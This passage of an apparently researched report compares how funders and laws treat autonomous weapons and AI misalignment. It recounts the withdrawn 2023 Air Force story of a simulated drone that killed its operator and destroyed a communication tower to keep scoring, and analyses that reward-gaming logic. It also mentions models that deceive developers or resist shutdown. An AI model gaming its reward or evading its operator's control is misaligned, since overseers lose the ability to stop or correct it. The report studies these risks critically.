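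Maas and colleagues considered AI used in, around or against nuclear forces much more likely than swarms of autonomous weapons to contribute to a global catastrophe. They described six ways such AI could make escalation more likely. One reason for the ranking is the harm nuclear weapons can already do. The American war plan of 1962 would have killed an estimated 285 million people in the targeted countries alone. A swarm would have to be enormous to cause a global catastrophe, but a bad warning or recommendation from AI in a nuclear crisis would only have to contribute to a decision to launch.

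The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion. It has a separate entry for military AI, where it names the use of AI in nuclear command, control and communications as the most serious long-term risk. AI speeds up decisions, which leaves people less time to notice a mistake, and commanders may act on its recommendations without waiting for a detailed analysis.

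The military use that worries these researchers most falls outside both of the usual categories. Software that warns of an incoming missile or advises a general does not select and engage targets, so it is not an autonomous weapon under the GGE's definition. It can also cause harm without being misaligned. A warning system can raise a false alarm because its sensors are poor, and a tired officer can trust it too much. A funder that compares only autonomous weapons with misalignment could overlook this use.

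Other researchers say that military AI gets little attention in debates about AI risk. Simmons-Edler and colleagues note that the dangers of autonomous weapons have lately received less attention than those of superintelligent AI, although the dangers from weapons are nearer because they depend on fewer assumptions about future technology. AI Now Institute's *Safety and War* criticizes people who discuss AI safety for their silence about military systems already in use, which it calls "arguably the most high-stake risks".

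These critics are right that military AI is the more certain danger, which matters because a funder should multiply the size of a harm by its probability. But a high probability of thousands of deaths can still rank below a small probability of billions, so certainty alone doesn't determine the ranking. The assumptions behind advanced AI have also become easier to accept since Simmons-Edler and colleagues wrote in 2024. Coefficient Giving, the largest AI safety funder, cites rapid progress in AI capabilities as a reason to spend faster.

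### What Founders Pledge recommended

Founders Pledge, a non-profit that advises entrepreneurs on charitable giving, made the most detailed attempt to turn these arguments into advice for donors. Its researcher Christian Ruhl published the investigation in May 2022 as *Risks from autonomous weapon systems and military AI*. He concluded that autonomous weapons were neglected despite the publicity about killer robots. Founders Pledge's *Autonomous weapon systems and military artificial intelligence (AI) applications report* gives three reasons:

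- The largest organisations concentrate on humanitarian problems, which leaves the effects on war between great powers and on nuclear stability neglected.
- Few people study those strategic effects, and they receive even less funding.
- The most popular solution, a treaty ban, is not the most tractable one.

The third reason is about tractability, but it supports the same conclusion. A donor who thinks the treaty will fail sees little value in the money already going to a campaign for it.

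Ruhl advised donors to fund research on strategic risks and on confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make rivals less likely to misread each other. For example, two navies could tell each other how their unmanned ships will behave in an encounter. He also advised working with the states most likely to build autonomous weapons, possibly starting with talks between two of them, instead of trying to include every state.

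The Geneva talks have so far supported his doubts about a treaty. Other readers of Aguirre's argument had similar doubts. One wrote in a comment on the LessWrong copy of his post that FLI treated it as obvious that some law would help, without showing that any particular law would work or do more good than harm.

But confidence-building measures depend on many of the same governments that resisted a treaty. They also serve a different purpose, since an agreement between two navies could make an accidental war less likely but would not protect a civilian whom a drone mistakes for a soldier. Stop Killer Robots and Founders Pledge can therefore back different solutions without disagreeing about the facts.

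### The grants that followed

The largest grant with a documented link to the investigation is $1.86 million in seed funding for a new research institute at the University of California. According to Founders Pledge's *Berkeley Risk and Security Lab*, the lab would work on several of the solutions in Founders Pledge's report on military AI, including work on AI in nuclear command and on confidence-building measures. Ruhl joined the lab's advisory board. Founders Pledge thought the lab could use more money but did not recommend it at that stage.

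Its fund for global catastrophic risks has since spent most of its money on other subjects. According to Founders Pledge's *2025 Impact Report*, the fund granted about $1.68 million to ten projects in 2025 and $3.57 million since it began. Roughly $990,000 of the 2025 money went to work on advanced AI, some of it combined with biosecurity, and $690,000 went to nuclear diplomacy and research. None of the ten projects was mainly about autonomous weapons. The closest was a $100,000 grant to teach arms control negotiators about advanced AI. That grant brings knowledge of AI to arms control, the reverse of the transfer Aguirre had in mind.

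In the first half of 2026, the fund directed over $1 million to five projects on frontier AI, according to Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026). Three of the projects were for better tests of AI models, such as whether a model will manipulate its users. In October 2026, the fund returned to military AI, giving $100,000 for talks on AI and nuclear risk run with the Berkeley lab and a UN research institute, according to the grant list in Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Risks Fund*.

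These choices are consistent with Ruhl's advice to work on strategic risks, since the fund paid for nuclear research and for talks between rival powers. Lerner links the fund's earlier grants for US-China dialogues on AI to a public commitment by Presidents Biden and Xi to keep humans in control of nuclear launches. The dialogues came first, but that alone does not show they caused the commitment, and Lerner works for the organisation that funded them.

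### How much money each risk attracts

The best funding figures are for AI safety. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and training in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expected to commit over $1 billion in 2026. One grant of $160 million, to a new alignment research organisation called Resolution, nearly equals the 2024 total.

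Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on 1 November, lists the other main funders. Its figures for 2025 add up to about $566 million, and its expected figures for 2026 to about $1.85 billion. Both totals include some double counting, because some funders give money to others on the list. Manifund puts Coefficient Giving's 2025 spending at $409 million, apparently by adding the spending of two Coefficient Giving funds, one of which covers catastrophic risks more broadly. Using Coefficient Giving's own figure lowers the 2025 total to about $508 million.

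No comparable total exists for autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2024* (2025) records $232,280 in small grants to member groups between April 2024 and March 2025, which supported national work in more than twenty countries and regional and thematic projects. The coalition received most of its funding through a foundation in Geneva and some from a private Japanese donor. Its priority for 2025 was to find more donors.

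| Funder or organisation | Period | Amount | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 2024 | $168 million | Technical AI safety, security and training |
| Coefficient Giving | 2025 | $351 million | The same |
| Coefficient Giving | 2026, expected | Over $1 billion | The same |
| Stop Killer Robots | April 2024 to March 2025 | $232,280 | Small grants only, excluding staff and its own campaigning |
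| Founders Pledge | One-off grant | $1.86 million | A lab that studies military technology, including AI |
| Future of Life Institute | 2025 | $45.2 million | All contributions received, for every subject |

Coefficient Giving's 2024 commitments were more than 700 times the coalition's small grants, but this ratio is misleading. The small grants are only part of the coalition's spending. Members such as Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch also pay for their own work, and governments contribute by hosting conferences. The AI safety figures include work on misuse and security that has little to do with misalignment. The comparison also leaves out what armed forces spend on making their own weapons safe.

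The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is the largest unknown because it works on both risks. Its *2025 Audited Financial Statements* show $45.2 million in contributions but do not break them down by campaign. Its *2024 FLI Audited Financials* list $7.3 million in grants and $8.6 million for other programmes, also without dividing them by risk. Even if FLI had spent all its 2025 contributions on autonomous weapons, the total would have been about an eighth of what Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety that year. AI safety therefore received more funding than autonomous weapons work, although nobody can measure the gap precisely.

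A gap that large makes autonomous weapons look neglected, as Aguirre and Ruhl both claimed, but it does not show that AI safety funding reduced funding for the weapons campaign. The campaign and Coefficient Giving rely on different donors, and nothing in their accounts suggests that anyone moved funds from one to the other. The campaign could have stayed small even if AI safety had never attracted a donor.

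### Whether the categories changed a grant

Founders Pledge is the best place to look for such an effect because it has grouped the two risks together and, later, separately. Ruhl (2022), *Announcing the Founders Pledge Global Catastrophic Risks Fund*, put autonomous weapons and transformative AI under one heading, "Risks from artificial intelligence". Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Risks Program* now places confidence-building measures for military AI with great power conflict and nuclear risk, and gives AI safety its own portfolio.

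Founders Pledge was already investigating military AI separately in 2022, and that work helped produce the Berkeley grant. In 2024 a second report, Founders Pledge's *New research and recommendations on Advanced AI*, recommended four other organisations, including the think tank Centre for Long-Term Resilience and the research group FAR.AI. The two investigations led to different grantees, as one would expect if the problems need different experts. A single investigation of "AI risk" might have missed the Berkeley lab, but Founders Pledge was also studying great power conflict at the time and could have found the lab that way.

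Open Philanthropy's experience suggests that a funding category based on advanced AI can include military work. It wrote in *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* that it chose grants for their likely effect on transformative AI, meaning AI that could change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. On those grounds it helped fund a 2020 report by Michèle Flournoy and colleagues on how the Pentagon should test machine learning systems. Open Philanthropy's only aim was to find better ways to gain confidence in advanced AI systems, but the grant also served armies, which need the same thing for much simpler systems.

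Neither case proves that the category decided the outcome. Funders publish the grants they make but seldom the proposals they reject, so outsiders cannot see whether a funder rejected a weapons project because it did not count as AI safety.

Broad categories do make neglectedness harder to measure. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* analyses about $34 million in grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor is the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, and assigns 86% to "AI". A donor cannot tell from that label whether any of the money went to work on autonomous weapons. FLI's accounts leave the same uncertainty about a much larger sum.

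## The 2023 report of a drone that killed its operator, and evidence on public attention

In June 2023 a story spread that a US Air Force drone had killed its operator in a simulation to protect its score. The story seemed to show an armed machine that was also misaligned, but the Air Force said no such simulation had taken place. Critics often argue that frightening stories about AI distract from harms that are already happening. Experiments have found no consistent sign that warnings about extinction make people care less about present harms. They provide much less evidence about autonomous weapons, and almost none about how legislators and funders divide their time and money.

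### Hamilton's account and its correction

Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told the story at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. The conference ran on 23 and 24 May 2023, according to Académie de l'air et de l'espace's *RAeS Future Combat Air and Space Capabilities Summit*. The society published a summary of Hamilton's talk, which The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator Was...* reproduces. In this account, trainers taught a simulated drone to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites, with a human making the final decision on each strike. The drone earned points for destroying sites, but the operator sometimes refused permission. The drone attacked the operator because, Hamilton said, that person "was keeping it from accomplishing its objective". When the trainers deducted points for killing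 the operator, the drone destroyed the communication tower the operator was using to stop it.

On 1 June DroneXL (2023) reported this as "a recent US military simulation". Social media users shared it widely, and some news outlets repeated it, according to Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023). On 2 June the society added a correction. Hamilton admitted that he "mis-spoke" and said the story was a hypothetical "thought experiment" from outside the military. The same day, Air Force Times (2023) quoted Ann Stefanek, an Air Force spokesperson, who also called it a thought experiment and said the service "has not conducted any such AI-drone simulations".

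Stefanek also suggested that Hamilton's remarks had been taken out of context. That explanation is weak, because the society had quoted him as saying "we were training it in simulation", which gave reporters good reason to take him literally. The War Zone pointed out that a press office at headquarters might not know about a small virtual test at Hamilton's base in Florida. But Hamilton withdrew the claim, though he still called the result a "plausible outcome". Full Fact found no evidence that the incident had happened and could not establish who had devised the thought experiment.

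### Which parts of the story are realistic

The scoring problem is real, and it resembles the one with the boat-racing agent in CoastRunners. Suppose there are ten missile sites worth 10 points each, and the operator refuses half of the strikes. A drone that obeys earns 50 points, while one that kills the operator and attacks every site earns 100. If the trainers deduct 60 points for killing the operator, that plan earns only 40, so obeying is better. But destroying the tower carries no penalty and still earns 100, so the drone still has an incentive to get around the operator in ways the trainers haven't penalized.

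A better rule would give no points for a strike that the operator had not approved, so the drone would gain nothing by silencing the operator. Even then, the drone could raise its score by making harmless sites look dangerous so that the operator approved more strikes. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) compares this kind of difficulty to the story of King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then could not eat.

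If the simulation allowed the drone to fire at the operator, the software could learn the tactic by trial and error and repeat it because it scored well, without having to understand what it was doing. Hamilton said the system "started realizing" the operator was in its way, which implies more thought than the example requires.

Other details are harder to believe. The War Zone asked how a drone that needed its operator's approval to fire could have attacked the operator. The drone must have been able to ignore a refusal, which a physical lock on its weapons would have prevented. The War Zone also asked why the trainers would deduct points for attacking their own side instead of making such attacks impossible.

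Nobody had seen a weapon carry out the attack in the story. Hamilton told the society that the Air Force had not tested any armed AI in this way, "real or simulated". His statement covers one air force up to June 2023, so it doesn't rule out a similar failure elsewhere or later. The story illustrates a failure that researchers had already seen in games, but it adds no evidence that weapons behave this way.

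The drone is also an odd example of an autonomous weapon, because under the definition that states later agreed on in Geneva, it would not count as one while a person approved each target. A rule requiring human approval would not have helped, because the design already required it. The designers would have needed better scoring and a lock that the software could not bypass.

### How the press covered the Lords' 2018 report

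The press had already been accused of reducing AI policy to killer robots. In a speech to the House of Lords, *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Report*, Lord Holmes recalled working on the 2018 report by the House's AI committee. He said that, of all the lines the committee gave the media, the press wanted "something like" "Killer robots will destroy humanity, says Lords committee".

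Holmes was speaking from memory and did not claim to be quoting a real headline. Johnston's article in the Scottish magazine Holyrood, *UK Government is at risk of "stumbling into dangerous territory"* (2018), had a more restrained headline and reported the committee's warning about "killer robots". It fairly described one part of the report, which had criticised the British definition of autonomous weapons, but its focus was narrow. The committee's own announcement, *UK can lead the way on ethical AI, says Lords Committee* (UK Parliament, 2018), emphasised the economic benefits of AI and the case for putting ethics at the centre of its development.

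The headline Holmes remembered combines a weapon that kills people with a threat to the human species, whereas Holyrood's mentions only the weapon. One article can't show how most of the press behaved, but it does suggest that Holmes remembered the coverage as combining the two more than it did. He still thought autonomous weapons were an important subject, and in the same speech he asked the government to reconsider a definition of them.

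### Extinction warnings and concern about present harms

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) is the best direct test of the distraction claim. Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. They randomly assigned each person to see either no headlines or five headlines with short introductions on one topic, which was existential risk, immediate harms or benefits. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups differed in content but not in style.

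Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were and how much impact they would have. The table compares people who saw headlines on existential risk with those who saw none. The adjusted *p*-value is roughly the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of hypotheses tested. Researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as statistically significant.

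| Rating | Study and scale | Effect in points | Adjusted *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 (1 to 5) | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 (1 to 5) | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 (1 to 10) | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 (1 to 5) | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 (1 to 5) | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 (1 to 10) | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 (1 to 10) | +0.36 | 0.37 |
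| | 3 (1 to 10) | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 (1 to 10) | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 (1 to 10) | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about existential harm. The only sign that they distracted people from immediate harms was a fall of 0.42 points in the perceived impact of those harms in the second study. The fall narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the larger third study did not reproduce it. Half of the second sample was British and the third was entirely American, so the reaction could still be specific to Britain. In the third study, people in every group considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

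The paper's title is therefore slightly stronger than its results, which show no consistent evidence of distraction but do not rule out a small effect. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. Participants could also rate both kinds of harm highly, so they never had to choose between them. The immediate harms they rated were mainly problems such as bias, misinformation and job losses, so the experiments do not show that extinction warnings leave concern about autonomous weapons unchanged.

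A newer experiment supports the finding that such warnings can change opinions in one sitting. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 815 Americans between January and May 2026, before and after they read several articles. The 97 who read about catastrophic dangers afterwards had a worse view of AI's effect on society and less faith in safety testing. The researchers calculated that the data on society were about 147,000 times more likely if opinions had changed than if they had not, and the data on safety testing about 37 times more likely. The evidence favoured little or no change in whether people held users and developers responsible for harms, and was inconclusive on whether views about humans losing control of AI had changed. This part of the study had no comparison group, so answering the questions the first time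 could itself have affected people's later answers.

The other participants read neutral articles about language models or recommendation systems. Some versions described the software as if it were a person, for example by saying that models "think", and others described the same facts in mechanical terms. The wording made little or no immediate difference to participants' opinions. If that holds for armed drones too, Hamilton's phrase "started realizing" probably affected readers less than the killing he described.

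Some campaigners think extinction warnings are a poor way to mobilise people. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that concern rises more when messages are about nearby harms, such as lost jobs or damage to mental health. Several of the researchers work for advocacy groups and have a professional interest in which messages work. Their argument is compatible with Hoes and Gilardi's result, because a warning can leave people's existing worries intact and still fail to get them to act.

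### Killer robots and attitudes to weapons

Opponents of a ban on autonomous weapons have accused campaigners of frightening the public with science fiction. The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested this on a representative sample of 1,000 Americans and described the results in an article for Good Authority. They varied whether questions referred to the weapons as "killer robots". They also asked which popular science fiction films and series people had seen. Half of the sample answered this before giving their opinions on the weapons, so that the science fiction would be fresh in their minds, and the other half answered afterwards.

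Neither the label nor the reminder had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons, especially when the film questions came first. Young and Carpenter call the effect among these fans strong but give no figure for it in their article. The study did not assign people to watch the films, so viewers may already have differed from others. But the order of the questions was random, which makes it more likely that the reminder itself increased opposition among fans. When participants explained their views in their own words, few mentioned science fiction.

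Carpenter wrote elsewhere that the phrase "killer robots" seemed to affect media coverage, though it did not increase public fear. That fits the coverage of the Lords' report, where a headline used the phrase.

Public support for autonomous weapons seems to depend more on the reasons given for using them than on what they are called. According to *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of surveys, a 2015 American experiment found 41% support when researchers described the weapons as offensive and no more effective than the alternatives, and 61% when they described them as more effective and as protection for American soldiers.

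*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), the most recent large survey, examined whether people's views of AI in general carry over to its military uses. It surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States, in January 2026. Participants rated six uses, from analysing satellite images to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. The fully autonomous system was the least popular in every country, but its average rating fell below the middle of the seven-point scale only in Britain.

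People who saw more benefits in AI tended to support its military use much more, by 0.45 points for each extra point on the benefits scale. Moral opposition to machines making life-and-death decisions hardly predicted support for the six uses together (standardised coefficient −0.02), but it did predict lower support for the fully autonomous system alone (−0.17).

Surprisingly, people who saw more risk in AI, including a risk to humanity's existence, were slightly more supportive of military AI. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some may want their own country to have a dangerous technology if its rivals are developing it. Others may regard AI as important, with large benefits and large risks. The survey cannot distinguish between these explanations or show cause and effect, but it gives reason to doubt that fear of extinction will build support for a weapons ban.

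### The philosophical case against the distraction claim

A widely cited version of the distraction claim came from a 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature*. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply, quotes the editorial's conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". The editors also said that talk of doomsday encourages countries to race to develop AI, which could produce new military technology and make a catastrophic conflict more likely.

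Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the popular argument in two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk has four effects on business and politics. The second is that, if it does, it distracts from the real harms of today's AI. For each effect, they ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it and whether it would distract anyone.

| Alleged effect | Their answer |
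|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT explains this more simply. The money could also help with present harms. |
| Technology executives dominate the debate and argue for self-regulation | They are prominent, but many academics and politicians take part too. Executives owe their influence mainly to existing wealth and power. |
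| Companies steer the debate towards the future | There is little evidence of this. Google's chief executive, for example, publicly criticised biased images made by its own Gemini model. |
| Politicians legislate for future AI | California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. |

They conclude that the distraction claim is "largely unsupported", because attention is not always fixed and concern about one risk can increase interest in others. They acknowledge that some trade-offs are real. For instance, a regulator worried about bias might focus on cleaning training data, which might do little to reduce existential risk.

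The reply is strongest on causation, since critics tend to infer a causal link from the simultaneous growth of extinction warnings and corporate influence. It is weaker as proof that no distraction occurs. California's choices are a single example, and a company can apologise for biased images while still preferring to talk to legislators about the distant future. The philosophers also cite steady or growing interest in AI ethics in internet searches, but interest could have grown faster without the extinction debate. They hardly address Nature's point about a military race, the one most relevant to autonomous weapons. One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute and so has a stake in the answer, though readers can check the argument without relying on him.

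### Legislators' time and funders' money

Survey respondents can be very worried about two risks at once, but a parliamentary committee with time for one inquiry has to choose, and so does a foundation that has already allocated most of its budget. Opinion surveys don't measure these decisions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, therefore treats Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence about individuals and leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulatory attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

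Some legislators share the critics' worry. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition and hermeneutical injustice?* reports that the House of Lords called fears for human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues. The near-term security risks it mentions are cyber attacks, child sexual exploitation material, terrorist content and disinformation. The list does not include autonomous weapons, so a legislature could follow this advice fully without spending more time on them.

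A proper test would compare hearings, bills and staff assignments before and after extinction warnings became common, ideally across legislatures that were lobbied about extinction risk to different degrees. A test of funders would need data on the proposals they rejected as well as the grants they made. A fall in work on weapons would still need careful interpretation, because a war or a change of government could also cause it.

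Military AI can also receive little attention for reasons unrelated to public concern. Holmes praised the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park but noted that it "did not involve defence". If the organisers decided that in advance, military AI would have been excluded however worried the public was.

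## AI laws and bodies that leave out military uses

Like the Bletchley summit, the European Union's AI Act, the Council of Europe's convention on AI and the UN's scientific panel on AI all exclude military uses. Diplomats discuss those uses at separate meetings, which have yet to produce a binding rule. Lawmakers drew the line according to who uses a system and for what purpose, regardless of how it might fail, so the line does not separate autonomous weapons from misalignment, although it may appear to. It excludes a misaligned model in an army headquarters but not a police robot that selects its own targets.

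### The two European exclusions

The AI Act is the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. According to the text in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, the Act does not apply to AI systems to the extent that anyone sells or uses them "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". This exclusion covers both ministries and private companies, whether or not anyone has modified the system.

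The word "exclusively" limits the exemption for general-purpose models. If a company sells the same model to hospitals and an army, the model is not exclusively military, so the company should still have to follow the Act, although the army's own use falls outside it. A version built only for the army is exempt.

The legislators explained the exclusion in an introductory paragraph of the Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24*. They cited Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, which leaves national security to the member states. They also argued that defence policy is subject to public international law, which they called "the more appropriate legal framework" for military AI. That argument is good for the decision to fire a weapon, on which international humanitarian law (IHL) has detailed rules, but weaker for a model that has learned the wrong goal. IHL requires a commander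 to take precautions but does not tell a developer how to test software.

The Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 countries that works on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, adopted its Framework Convention on AI in May 2024. Under one clause quoted by SecurityWeek, a party "shall not be required to apply" the convention to activities that protect its national security interests. Under another, matters of national defence "do not fall within the scope" of the convention. A government could therefore choose to apply the convention to its intelligence services, but its army would remain outside the treaty.

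Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) describes the national security clause as a blanket exemption that applies whatever type of organisation does the work. SecurityWeek quotes Francesca Fanucci of the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), who called the wording of the convention's principles "overbroad" and full of caveats. The article adds that governments can describe almost anything as national security when international tensions are high. According to the European Commission (2025), exempt activities must still respect international human rights law and democratic institutions.

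The convention also excludes research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This exclusion could matter as much for misalignment as the military one does, because a model that deceives its developers or resists shutdown may do so in the laboratory, months before it goes on sale.

### The UN panel and the International AI Safety Report

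In August 2025, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) created a panel of 40 scientists and other experts to summarise research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. It also created an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance for governments, companies and civil society. The resolution's preamble states that the panel and the Dialogue are "limited to the non-military domain".

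By contrast, the UN General Assembly's December 2024 resolution, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications*, "does not cover artificial intelligence in the civilian domain". *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, calls this "a clear separation" between the UN's work on military and civilian AI.

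Civilian and military uses are easy to separate for a missile or a system that recommends films, but a general-purpose model can have both. The panel may summarise research on whether such a model resists shutdown in an office. Its mandate does not cover the same behaviour in an army's command system, although armies could still read its findings. While states were still negotiating, Global Partners Digital, which campaigns on human rights and technology, warned in *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025) that this limit could exclude many systems with both civilian and military uses.

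The International AI Safety Report, which is separate from the UN panel, is limited to one type of technology, general-purpose AI. This scope excludes a munition that follows radar signals, but does not by itself exclude a general-purpose model used by a soldier. It suits research on misalignment better than the UN panel's exclusion of military uses, since a model can have the same fault whoever uses it.

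### How American states define catastrophic risk

Three states, first California and then New York and Illinois, have passed laws on "frontier" models, the most capable general-purpose ones. California's law, SB 53, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025).

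The harm must also come about in one of three ways, which the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) lists:

1. The model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
2. The model acts without meaningful human oversight, and its conduct is either a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
3. The model evades the control of its developer or user.

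California's definition comes closer to a combined category than anything in the European texts. Its second item could cover a drone that chose and killed 60 civilians without supervision, if a frontier model was flying it. Its third item is loss of control in the sense AI researchers use. The same companies have to assess both risks.

But the definition excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government", which removes most of what the American armed forces do. The exclusion does not mention foreign armies or state and local police, and it does not cover unlawful federal activity. Whether a strike was lawful may depend on international humanitarian law, which a state AI regulator has little experience applying. Even without the exclusion, most ordinary combat would probably fall outside the second item, because a soldier who lawfully kills an enemy has not committed murder.

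New York's legislature used a similar test when it first passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. It covered a model that acted without meaningful human intervention and did something that would be a serious crime if a human did it. Lawmakers later amended the act to bring it closer to California's law. Illinois passed its own law, SB 315, in 2026.

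### The separate talks on military AI

States discuss military AI in several forums. The broader talks cover autonomous weapons as well as software that analyses intelligence, plans logistics or advises commanders.

| Forum | Subject | Latest result |
|---|---|---|
| GGE under the CCW | Autonomous weapons | Two more years of talks, agreed in November 2026 |
| General Assembly resolution 80/57 | Autonomous weapons | Adopted in December 2025 by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions |
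| General Assembly resolution 80/58 | AI in the military domain | Adopted in December 2025 by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions |
| REAIM summits | Responsible military AI | 35 of 85 countries signed a declaration in February 2026 |

Bruun and colleagues, the source of these vote counts, note that the United States supported the previous year's resolution on autonomous weapons but opposed this one. They attribute the change partly to the new administration and to rising tensions between countries. Russia, Israel and North Korea also voted against both resolutions. At the same meeting, the Assembly adopted a third text, on the risks of using AI in the command and control of nuclear weapons (United Nations, *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*). Researchers who study global catastrophes tend to worry more about that use than about drone swarms.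 Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, reports that the United States and Russia also opposed scrutiny of military AI at the committee stage.

States have thought more about autonomous weapons than about other military uses of AI. When the UN Secretary-General asked for their views on autonomous weapons in 2024, 73 states replied. Only 31 replied to a similar request about other military AI, according to Bruun and colleagues. The report on the second request, published in June 2025, lists loss of human control among the main dangers, especially when force is involved. It also records proposals for guardrails against malfunctions, clear limits on what a system may do, and ways to trace how it reached a result. An AI safety researcher would recognise all of these, so the military talks do cover misalignment to some extent, though participants rarely use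 the word.

The General Assembly can also consider uses of autonomous weapons that the CCW mostly leaves out. At its informal consultations in New York in May 2025, 96 states discussed subjects such as police use of these weapons and their spread to armed groups.

A further three days of talks on military AI followed in Geneva in June 2026. Most of the states there wanted a new UN process, and many suggested a working group open to every member, according to Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain*. The United States stayed away, Russia attended but insisted on consensus, and China supported a new process. Many governments also wanted to see what the CCW would decide in November before committing themselves. They gained little by waiting, because the CCW agreed only to more talks, with "no firm commitment", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*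 (2026).

The Netherlands started the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits, which governments, companies and researchers attend, in 2023. At summits before 2026, around 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed a non-binding "blueprint for action", according to Dawn. At the February 2026 summit in A Coruña, Spain, 35 countries signed 20 non-binding principles, including human responsibility for AI weapons, clear chains of command and robust testing. The United States and China did not sign. Kenya will host the next summit in April 2027.

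### One model in three uses

Suppose a company trains a frontier model and sells it in California and the EU as an office assistant. An army buys the model and uses it to propose targets to an officer. Later, the army puts a copy on a drone that selects and attacks vehicles without human approval.

| Use | EU AI Act | SB 53 | IHL | Draft CCW rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office assistant | Applies | Applies to the company | Not relevant | Not relevant |
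| Proposing targets | Covers the company's civilian product, but not the army's use | Excludes risks from lawful federal use | Applies | Would not apply, because a human selects the target |
| Selecting and attacking targets | Excludes the army's use | Excludes risks from lawful federal use | Applies | Would apply if states adopted them |

AI legislation covers the office assistant better than any other use. SB 53 requires the company that trains it to consider catastrophic risk, and the EU's Code of Practice also covers loss of control. If the assistant drafts a misleading report because it has learned to please its users, the company can correct it with further training and the users can stop relying on it.

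The same tendency to please is much more dangerous in a model that advises on targets. A model that learned to produce answers people approve of might recommend targets that look convincing to an officer even when the evidence behind them is poor. IHL requires the officer to take feasible precautions, so a careless approval could break the law. But IHL does not specifically require anyone to check whether the model favours persuasive recommendations over accurate ones.

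The company may have tested its civilian product for this fault, but tests involving emails and spreadsheets would be weak evidence about how the model chooses between a weapons store and a warehouse. States that have joined the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions must legally review new weapons and methods of warfare, but they may disagree about whether advisory software counts as either. The draft CCW rules would not cover this use because a person still selects the target. The General Assembly's resolution on military AI and the REAIM principles do cover it, but neither is binding.

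Once an AI model on a drone selects targets itself, the drone is an autonomous weapon under the GGE's definition. States that have joined the 1977 protocol must give it a legal review, and if it is American, the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons also applies. The commander must still be able to use it while respecting distinction and proportionality.

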